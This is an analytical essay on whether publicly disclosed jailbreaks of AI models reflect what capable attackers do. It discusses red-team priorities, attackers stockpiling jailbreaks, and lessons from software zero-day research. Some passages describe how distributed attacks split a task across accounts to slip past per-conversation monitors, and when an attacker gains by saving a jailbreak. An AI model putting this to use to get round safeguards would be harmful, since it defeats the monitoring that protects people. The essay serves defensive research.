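# Do public jailbreaks show what capable attackers would do? Streetlight bias in setting red-team priorities

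## Jailbreaks, red teams and the streetlight effect

A jailbreak is a way to get past an AI model's safeguards and obtain help that its developer wants it to refuse. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with, for example, building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. At first, users could get round these refusals with very little effort. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a text from ChatGPT's first months that users could add to a request to get an answer on almost any forbidden subject.

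Developers learn of most jailbreaks because someone discloses them, such as a hobbyist who posts one online or a researcher who claims a reward. An attacker who means harm has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret. The jailbreaks a developer knows of (visible attacks) may therefore differ from those that people use undetected, hold back or could still find (unseen attacks).

### What a jailbreak has to get past

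Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four layers of safeguards for its model Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls limit who may use which version of a model. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's first generation cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a newer two-stage design. The first stage uses very little compute to check the model's internal activity in every exchange, and it sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines the question and answer together.

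Offline monitoring happens after the conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that it can use more powerful classifiers than the live ones because no user is waiting for a reply. It comes too late to stop the answer, but it gives staff a chance to spot a jailbreak in use and act on it.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few harmful tasks, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them with the same technique. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be. CNAS describes a text that works across many requests, even in unrelated fields. In 2025, Anthropic required only that a technique work across questions within one field, such as chemical or biological weapons. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition used.

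Universal jailbreaks can be much harder to find than narrow ones. In a public challenge against an early set of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they assume that the attackers who need help are novices. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of limited use. The company is not certain of this, since a novice might get a good plan quickly and carry it out alone. It also says its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. This weakness matters for expert attackers, meaning malicious users with far more skill, time or money than most, such as state groups or organised criminals. They may already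 know most of the steps and need only a narrow jailbreak.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) treats the effect as one of the psychological biases that steer scientists towards subjects that are easy to study.

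Ordinary sampling bias differs from the streetlight effect because the evidence is already skewed when it reaches the observer, however willing the observer is to look elsewhere. A developer that reads every report it receives still has a biased sample, because attackers who hide don't send reports. The next section describes this filtering formally. The streetlight effect begins when the developer chooses where to search and sends its testers back to familiar techniques because examples and scoring tools are already available.

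Searchers need not be drunk, or even careless, to do this. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, built a model in which perfectly rational people choose among projects of low, medium or high value over two rounds. After the first round everyone sees what the others found. Now suppose that somebody reveals one medium project before the start. A person will stick with it, and try nothing new, if

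M − E > p × (H − M)

where M is the value of the known project, E the average value of an untried one, H the high value, and p the chance that an untried project has it. The left side is what a person expects to lose by exploring in the first round. The right side is the expected gain in the second.

An invented example shows how this can hurt. In two rounds, five people each choose one of five projects. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 30% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth 10, so an untried project is worth 2.2 on average. If everyone knows of a project worth 4, trying another one loses an average of 1.8 in the first round and gains only 0.6 in the second, so all five choose the known project twice and end with 8 each. Without that knowledge, they would each try a different project and then all move to the best one. They would average about 8.35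 each, with a 41% chance of finding a project worth 10.

In the laboratory version, revealing a medium option lowered groups' payoffs by 5% and their chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference. Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked at research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely where early work had found a fairly promising gene than where it had found only unpromising ones. Competition between the searchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

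A public jailbreak is much like the medium project in that it is real, already known and worth some work. But scientists lose little by passing over a mediocre gene, whereas a developer who passes over a public jailbreak leaves a vulnerability that anyone can use. Working on visible attacks is a mistake only when it prevents a search that would have found something worse.

### From a reported attack to a red-team plan

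In a typical case from June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company's staff reviewed the report, found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

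Convenience can affect a team's priorities as soon as reports arrive. Staff can rerun a single prompt in minutes, but an attack spread over several accounts and many days is much harder to reproduce, so a busy team has an obvious reason to start with the prompt. The team learns of unreported attacks only if monitoring or misuse investigations catch them.

Next, engineers turn the reproduced attack into training data. One example is too little to train a classifier on, so they have a language model write variations of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six families of jailbreak, with 1,000 generated variations for each. After seeing one example per family, the best defence cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help) more than 240-fold against further attacks of the same type, and more than 15-fold against altered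 versions it had not seen.

Both results are good, and the second suggests that work on visible attacks gives some protection against unseen ones. But the altered versions were related to the six known families. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may not hold when the attacker is careful.

Anthropic ran a similar trial on about 16,000 prompts from its outside testers. Engineers trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. Here the defence worked against later attacks, but they came from the same testing programme as the earlier ones, so the trial is little evidence of how well it would work against people with other aims and methods.

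The attack then goes into a regression test, a fixed set of old attacks that engineers run against each new version to check that past flaws have not come back. One of Anthropic's sets came from bounty hunters' successful attacks on an early system. Older classifiers scored 93.1% on it, and the version due for release scored 98.3%. Such scores are easy to produce and compare, which makes them useful but also means they can mislead. They rise as the developer gets better at stopping attacks it has already seen.

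The last step is planning the next round of red-teaming. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red teams originally imitated one particular enemy. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Red-teaming of AI was much looser. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and a large body of research, and criticised the field for vague purposes, conflicting ideas of who the attacker was and unclear follow-up.

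They also found a streetlight effect in red-teaming itself. Crowdsourced testers, who had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and may have left harder areas untested. Companies now commission much longer tests for specific dangers, but any tester with a deadline still has the same incentive to look for quick successes.

Anthropic also openly considers a jailbreak's visibility when deciding what to fix. In 2025 it named four factors that would shape its response to a jailbreak: public availability, which it listed first, the jailbreak's quality, the resources a fix would take and the effect on legitimate users. Its draft 2026 severity scale also gives higher scores to techniques that are easy to obtain. This is reasonable because more people can use a public technique. The resources a fix takes are also a fair consideration, but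 they have nothing to do with how dangerous an attacker is, and a long run of easy fixes can look like progress against attackers in general.

### Who looks for jailbreaks

Hobbyists are the most visible group. One hacker, known as Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots on X and announced that he had bypassed Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Bounty hunters work for money. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. In its 2025 report, the company calculated that a top reward of $26,000 for about 50 hours of skilled work comes to $520 an hour.

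Professional red teams work with the developer from the start. Those that tested Fable 5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, came from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and the company itself, and spent thousands of hours on it in total. Their finds feed back into the defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions a universal jailbreak that government testers produced with an automated system, and that the company was using to improve its safeguards. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

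Malicious users mostly become visible when somebody catches them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. The table separates ordinary misusers from expert attackers. Its entries are rough, and those for expert attackers are based more on reasoning about their incentives than on observation.

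| Group | Aim | Skill | Budget | Reason to stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Curiosity, reputation | Mixed; some are very good with prompts | Spare time | Hardly any, since they want an audience |
| Bounty hunters | Prize money | High with prompts | Dozens of hours, unpaid if they fail | None towards the developer, who pays for the report |
| Professional red teams | Finding weaknesses first | High, often with subject experts | Up to thousands of hours | None towards the developer; they may keep details from the public |
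| Ordinary misusers | Fraud, hacking and other harm | Low to moderate | Small | Fear of losing the account or of arrest |
| Expert attackers | Espionage, sabotage, large-scale crime | High in their own field; they can hire people who are good with prompts | Large, with time to wait | Strong: exposure ends the access and may identify them |

Anthropic distinguishes between expertise in the harmful task and expertise in handling language models, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. A hobbyist may be better than a military hacker at getting past a classifier, yet not know which answers the hacker would want.

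Are visible attacks representative of what capable malicious users do, or would do? When developers decide what their red teams should try next, how much weight should they give these attacks relative to hypotheses about attackers they have not seen? Answering one question does not settle the other. A public jailbreak that no expert would bother with may still need fixing within the day, because thousands of less skilled people can copy it.

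In 2025, Anthropic judged publicly known universal jailbreaks to be the most important threat, and its February 2026 risk report still had a section on them. The company thought an attacker was unlikely to get lasting help from a private one, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists did. This argument holds only if the people who publish or report jailbreaks search in the same places as expert attackers, and at least as well.

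## Why the attacks that become public are a filtered sample

Developers can study an attack only after it passes through three filters. Someone has to look for jailbreaks and target a particular kind of forbidden help. Then the finder has to disclose the jailbreak, or a monitor has to catch it. Each filter lets some kinds of attack through more easily than others.

### Who attacks

The people who openly attack language models mostly mean no harm. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed dozens of them and defined their activity as "limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual". A criminal who runs automated attacks for money falls outside this definition in both motive and method. The study is good evidence about people who agree to talk to researchers, but malicious attackers have little reason to do so.

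Research collections draw on the same people. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, chosen to cover a broad range of realistic techniques. They came from Anthropic's bounty programme, government testers in the UK and the US, and academic papers. Experienced red-teamers developed most of them against deployed safeguards, which makes this a better set than earlier ones that relied mainly on academic attacks. But everyone in these three groups had a reason to disclose what they found.

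### What they aim at

Some forbidden requests are much harder to unlock than others. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AISI, reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A hobbyist who wants a screenshot to post will naturally choose a ten-minute target, especially since readers can recognise a shocking answer at a glance but few could judge whether a laboratory protocol is correct. Someone who wants the protocol itself has to spend the five hours. A developer can therefore learn much more from public jailbreaks about its weakest protections than about its strongest.

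Academics aim for publishable results. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the security researcher Javier Rando asks colleagues to consider whether they are about to find a new vulnerability or just a better attack on an old one. He thinks a better attack on an old vulnerability is of little academic interest. Researchers also need attacks that others can rerun. All 28 jailbreaks in the collection described above are templates that a program can apply to any request, and 19 of them disguise the text with a cipher. A cover story that the attacker adjusts after every reply won't fit into a template, even if it works well.

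Malicious users had adopted at least one technique before academics studied it. They split a harmful task among many user accounts so that each part looks innocent. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built what they believe to be the first general attack of this kind in the research literature, and acknowledged that real attackers were already using the technique.

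### What gets shown or caught

Malicious users may share a jailbreak with their allies without making it public, so an unpublished jailbreak may still be known to quite a few people. According to a second-hand account on a podcast page, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cambridge researchers found that cells of Boko Haram, a militant group based in Nigeria, trained one another in jailbreaking. The group was using language models to develop explosives.

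Well-meaning people who find jailbreaks may also keep them private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard set of tests, advises against releasing exact prompts, templates or code, partly because attackers could reuse them and partly because developers could tune their systems to the known test items without making them more robust in general. Under this policy, developers would learn in general terms how a safeguard failed, and only authorised reviewers would see the attacks themselves. That seems sensible, but it leaves outsiders with an even less complete public record.

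Monitors also catch some kinds of attack much more easily than others. Brown and colleagues tested this with tasks from hacking competitions. In their distributed attack, a weaker model gave a stronger model small pieces of the task in separate conversations, describing them as ordinary engineering work. The weaker model could solve none of the tasks alone, but with the stronger model's help it solved 37% to 40% of them.

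A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack that split the task up within a single conversation, but only 20% of those that spread it across several. If attackers used the two methods equally often, about five out of every six attacks this monitor caught would be single-conversation attacks. The monitor ran on a small and fairly old model, so a better one might narrow the gap. But no monitor that checks conversations separately can detect evidence that only appears when they are combined.

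The sample also changes when the developer changes its monitoring. Brown and colleagues built a second monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66% of the distributed attacks, while the standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. (The standard monitor scored higher here than in the first test because the set-up and alarm threshold differed.) A developer that installed the new monitor would see more distributed attacks even if attackers behaved the same way as before.

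### How much the filters can distort the picture

Let uᵢ be the share of all harmful use that relies on attacks of type i, and let vᵢ be the chance that an attack of this type becomes visible to the developer. Type i's share of the visible attacks is then

uᵢvᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ

where the lower part adds up the same product for every type. The visible shares match the true ones only if v is the same for all types. It does not have to be high. A developer that saw a random 1% of attacks would have a more accurate picture than one that saw half of them, if that half were all of one type.

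The following example uses invented numbers. "Showy single prompts" are short texts that work immediately and make good posts. "Patient pretexts" are believable cover stories an attacker keeps up over a long conversation. "Privately built attacks" are techniques a group develops for its own use.

| Type of attack | Share of harmful use (u) | Chance of becoming visible (v) | Visible attacks per 1,000 uses | Share of visible attacks |
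|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showy single prompts | 20% | 50% | 100 | 88% |
| Patient pretexts | 50% | 2% | 10 | 9% |
| Privately built attacks | 30% | 1% | 3 | 3% |

Showy prompts account for a fifth of the harmful use but almost nine-tenths of what the developer sees. Real collections may be even more lopsided, because hobbyists who intend no harm also post jailbreaks, which adds to the visible attacks but not to harmful use.

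In principle, the developer can undo the distortion by dividing each visible share by the matching v and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. With the correct values of v, this recovers the true shares of 20%, 50% and 30%.

But the developer has to guess how visible an attack is when the attacker has designed it to be invisible. Suppose it gets the first two values right but guesses 0.1% for privately built attacks instead of the correct 1%. It will conclude that these attacks make up 81% of harmful use. If it guesses 5%, it will conclude that they make up 8%. Privately built attacks would be the top priority under the first guess and the lowest under the second, even though the evidence is the same 113 visible attacks.

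Three visible private attacks per 1,000 uses is an average, and about one time in 20 the developer would see none. The correction would then estimate the share of private attacks as zero, whatever value of v it used.

Astronomers face a similar bias. Bright stars are visible from much farther away than dim ones, so surveys of the sky contain too many bright stars. Astronomers can correct for this by giving each star a weight based on the volume of space within which the survey could have detected it. They can calculate that volume because they know how light fades with distance. Developers have no comparable law for how an attacker's skill affects the chance of detection. They can test their monitors with their own attacks and count how many get caught, much as Brown and colleagues did, but this gives them v only for attacks their testers can think of.

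*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations and found that the attempts were not significantly more complex, even in specialised jailbreaking communities. Without correcting for which attacks get recorded, the study inferred that there are practical limits to how sophisticated attacks can get. It would have found the same thing if the most capable attackers were missing from the recordings. Its measures of complexity, such as variety of vocabulary and how far a text can be compressed, would also miss a patient pretext, because a good pretext reads like normal conversation. The result is useful evidence about typical attempts but weak evidence about the best ones.

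On the other hand, the unseen attacks aren't necessarily more sophisticated than the visible ones. Attackers have good reason to use the cheapest method that works. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that buying stolen passwords or recruiting an insider may be a cheaper and more reliable way to break into a company's systems than using a secret software flaw. An expert attacker might likewise use a public jailbreak for as long as it works.

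### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

The formula covers only attacks in current use. A jailbreak that an attacker finds and saves for later has no share of that use, so even perfect knowledge of v would not reveal it.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that capable attackers have good reason to wait. Its author is probably Davis Brown of the University of Pennsylvania, the first author of the study of distributed attacks. The writer thanks Brown's co-author Eric Wong and mentions forthcoming work on the same class of attacks, but this doesn't prove that Brown wrote the essay.

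Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch, so an attacker may get only one good opportunity to use it. AI models are also becoming more capable, so a jailbreak that still works next year will unlock more valuable help than it does today. But an attacker who waits risks losing the jailbreak, because the developer may improve its classifiers, someone else may find and report the same technique, or it may fail on the next model.

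The essay turns this into a small mathematical model. Suppose the attacker waits D months. The chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−D/h), where h is its half-life, the number of months in which this chance falls by half. The value of using a working jailbreak is 1 + D/t, where t is the number of months in which the capability of AI models doubles. If a jailbreak would bring in $100 today, it would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting D months is the product:

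V(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

One more month of waiting adds 1/t to the value of a working jailbreak. It also brings a further risk of losing everything, which costs the attacker (ln 2)/h of the value built up so far. (ln 2 is about 0.693.) Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost catches up with the gain:

1/t = (ln 2)/h × (1 + D/t)

Solving this for D gives the best delay:

D = max(0, h/ln 2 − t)

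The zero is there because nobody can wait a negative number of months.

For t, the essay uses 4.3 months, which is roughly how long the length of tasks that AI models can complete takes to double, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is about 13 months. By then it has a 47% chance of still working, but if it does, it will be worth about four times as much, so on average the attacker gets 1.9 times the value of using it at once. If the half-life is two months, the formula gives a negative delay, so the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The attacker gains by waiting only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

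If attackers do reason like this, developers may be overestimating their safeguards, because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal now. The essay also gives a simpler reason why developers may be overestimating them. Some groups could build strong jailbreaks but have not tried, because current models are still too weak to be useful to them. These groups would start looking once models became useful enough, whatever the half-life of a jailbreak.

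### Which attackers would wait

The essay states two assumptions. The first is that attackers are strategic about timing. The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example. The second is that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering new attacks. The essay acknowledges that this may be false for some models, since new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. If safeguards don't improve, an attacker loses little by using a jailbreak straight away.

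Value also may not grow in a straight line, according to a footnote, and the best delay depends heavily on how it grows. Suppose a jailbreak's value levels off at twice today's, perhaps because the attacker has a limited number of victims to rob. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay then falls from 13 months to 4.3, when the value stops growing. If value instead doubled with every doubling of capability, any jailbreak with a half-life of more than 4.3 months would be worth more the longer its owner waited, and the owner would never use it. This absurd prediction suggests that the model is better at showing the direction of the incentives than at predicting dates.

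In the essay's formula, a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today, but many attackers need money now, and few would value the two equally. If an attacker values a payment 10% less for every month of delay, and the half-life is 12 months, the best delay drops from 13 months to just under two. An attacker who discounts by more than about 16% a month should not wait at all.

Rivals also shorten the wait. The essay lists them among the things that determine a jailbreak's half-life but doesn't work out how much they matter. If better safeguards alone would give a jailbreak a half-life of 12 months, and discovery by others alone would give it six months, the two together give four months, and the best delay is about a month and a half. This supports Anthropic's argument that hobbyists and bounty hunters make private jailbreaks less useful, but only for techniques they are likely to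 find.

Fast patching can encourage attackers to use their secret jailbreaks soon or to save them, depending on what gets patched. General improvements that also stop jailbreaks the developer has never seen shorten the time a secret jailbreak keeps working, which encourages attackers to use what they have. Quickly fixing an attack the developer has just caught doesn't shorten that time for jailbreaks that are still secret, but it means an attacker may get to use each one only once, which is a reason to save it for something important.

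An older model by Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, separates these two effects. It deals with states that hold secret ways into an enemy's computers. Persistence (P) is the chance that such a resource will still work next year if its owner does not use it. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work if the owner does. The owner knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later, and so chooses a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. The value of the resource is

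V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for having to wait a year.

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, persistence is 80% and w is 0.9. If stealth is 10%, the owner should act only when the stakes are 3 or more. If stealth is 80%, the owner should act every year, and the resource is worth almost three times as much. Waiting is more worthwhile when some occasions are rare but very important. If the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then by the same formula the owner of the low-stealth resource should wait for 16 or 32. If the stakes never change, the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible, and their example is criminals who exploit stolen credit card details.

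An attacker who can use a jailbreak quietly many times has little reason to wait, since using it today does not prevent its use on a better model next year. The 2026 essay largely leaves this case out. How common it is depends on monitoring. When six people spent two months attacking the monitor that compares accounts, Brown and colleagues found that it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. The testers kept reusing variants of the same attacks, even when they switched accounts. Such a monitor makes repeated use riskier, which helps the developer but also gives a patient attacker more reason to save a jailbreak for one important occasion.

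Attackers also have less reason to save a jailbreak if they expect to find another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) observes that each jailbreak becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness remains. A group that can produce a new jailbreak every few months loses little if using an old one gets it blocked.

Some objections to the 2014 model also apply to the essay. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin complained that Axelrod and Iliev defined the stakes too vaguely and ignored what an attacker loses if discovered, such as good relations with another country. In their own version, if the gains and losses stay constant or shrink over time, the owner should use the weapon at once or never. Waiting makes sense in the essay's model only because the model assumes that the gains keep growing. A commentator at the University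 of Kent objected that the 2014 model requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things that cannot be measured.

The half-life of a jailbreak is one such guess. The essay gives no estimate of it and compares it only with secret software exploits, which by one estimate survive for about five years. The model predicts no delay if the half-life is two months and a delay of more than a year if it is 12 months, so the model cannot be used to tell whether anyone is holding jailbreaks back. In the model, the attackers most likely to do so have plenty of money, a few very important targets and a jailbreak that they could probably use only once. State groups fit this description better than ordinary criminals do. Axelrod and Iliev warned against judging one's vulnerability by the attacks one sees while the stakes are low or moderate.

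## What software security shows about known flaws and the flaws attackers use

Nobody knows how many jailbreaks attackers keep secret. For ordinary software, researchers have at least a sample of secret flaws and decades of records on published ones. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not released a fix (a patch), often because the maker doesn't know of it. Zero-days are roughly comparable to unseen attacks on AI models, and published vulnerabilities to visible ones.

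### How long secret exploits last

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examines 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private group that the report calls BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. Three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for signs that somebody else had found the same flaws.

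Ablon and Bogart could estimate a lifetime for 127 of the exploits, measured from the group's discovery of the flaw until an outsider made it public. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. The median exploit survived for 5.07 years (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 7.55), and the average was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

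They also calculated what share of a stockpile outsiders would rediscover in a given period if its owner regularly discarded exploits that had become public. The median was 5.76% in a year and 0.87% in 90 days. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, though the sample may have been too small to show such a pattern.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, arrived at higher rates. They examined 2,679 reported flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. For 12.7% of the flaws, at least two separate parties had reported the same one. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. (OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records were incomplete.)

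The two studies' results differ mainly because they compared different groups of people. Herr and colleagues measured how often people who report flaws find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled private group has kept secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws than the public does and use different techniques. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than an expert does by hand.

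Some flaws are also easier to find than others. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been found more than once, compared with 28.1% of those one severity level lower. A collection of reported flaws tends to include many that are easy to find, whereas a private group chooses flaws that are useful in an operation.

Part of the gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their yearly rate. If outsiders found secret exploits at a steady pace, a median life of 5.07 years would mean they found about 13% a year, which is close to the overall rate in the other study. The 5.76% figure is a median of yearly results that varied widely, and it covers a broader set of exploits, including some whose status was uncertain. But the studies still disagree about short periods. At 13% a year, outsiders would find about 3% of a stockpile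 in three months, whereas somebody had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws in that time.

Both studies have weaknesses. Few people report a flaw that is already public, so Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a patch came out and probably missed some. They object that RAND's data set is small and secret, which makes the result hard to check. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that they had no data on rival governments' stockpiles and used public discoveries as a weak substitute.

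RAND's comparison is more directly relevant to Anthropic's argument that bounty hunters and hobbyists would soon find a private jailbreak too. People who report software flaws often find the same ones as each other, but in a typical year they find only a small share of the flaws that one expert group keeps secret.

### Which published flaws attackers use

Most flaws listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue, are not known to have been used in an attack. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* estimates that about 6% of published flaws have been seen in attacks, and *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) puts the figure at 5% to 7%.

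The share for any single year is lower. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that attackers used less than 1% of flaws over the past year, although exploit code was available for about 10,500 flaws in 2025. AI generated a good deal of the new code, and much of it didn't work.

The number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, based on records kept by the security company VulnCheck. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of newly published ones, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers were known to have used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers may still use some of the recent flaws, since they often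 start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

Most organisations cannot patch every flaw at once, so they rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared CVSS and EPSS on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and imagined a security team with time to examine only the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws. Over the next 180 days, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to its list of flaws known to be exploited. The team would have caught five of those 40 using CVSS, 16 using EPSS, and an average of two by choosing at random.

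CVSS did badly partly because it gives so many flaws the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. Even the best possible tie-break would have raised the total only to nine. Among flaws from the first three months of 2026, CVSS caught four out of 11 and EPSS caught three, but a different tie-break could have put EPSS ahead.

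A software flaw's severity score describes how much harm the flaw could do, which is only one of the things an attacker considers. Severity scores for jailbreaks could likewise mislead developers who treat a high score as a prediction that attackers will use the jailbreak.

EPSS is better but still misses many exploited flaws. In the 2025 comparison, 21 of the 40 exploited flaws were on neither list. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 22.4% of the flaws it examined on CISA's list had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known. Attackers often exploit a flaw before defenders can rank it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, and attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day of publication. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 23.43%.

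Records of exploitation are incomplete too. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on these decoys using 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Garrity also found that a rise in exploited flaws from 2024 coincided with a change in record-keeping, when several security companies began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plug-ins. The true share of flaws that attackers use must therefore be higher than the recorded share, though nobody knows by how much.

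### Attackers who avoid work

The best argument for concentrating on visible attacks comes from research on the effort exploits require of attackers. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, proposed that attackers delay building new exploits while the old ones still bring in enough. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, developed the idea and tested it on more data.

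In their model, a new exploit has a high initial cost, while keeping an old one going costs almost nothing. Income from the old exploit falls as people patch their computers. The best time to introduce a new one is after a delay of

T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − G × δ/(λ + δ)]

where C is the cost of building the new exploit, r the revenue from each computer, G the number of extra computers the new exploit could reach, λ the rate at which people patch, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1.

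Attackers wait longer to introduce a new exploit if it costs more, and less time if it reaches more new victims. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new computers, so G is zero and attackers should rarely build one. But if a new exploit costs almost nothing, the attacker has no reason to wait.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions using attacks that Symantec's security software detected on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. They arranged the data into about 2.3 million records, each describing two successive attacks. They couldn't observe attackers' costs or revenue, so they used technical ratings of the flaws as substitutes and tested the direction of each effect.

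If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first, and attacks on two different flaws in the same version of a program should be the rarest combination. Repeated use of one flaw was the most common pattern in all four categories of software. The rest of the prediction held for plug-ins, but the results for servers were mixed. For office software, the researchers found no attacks on a second flaw.

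Attackers often used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the model. A single pair of flaws caused this result, and without that pair, the results matched the predicted order. The pair itself also fits the model, because the second exploit was almost a copy of the first with different variable names and took almost no effort to build.

Attackers also kept using the same exploits for years. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The 2015 study estimated that an exploit lasted two years before another replaced it.

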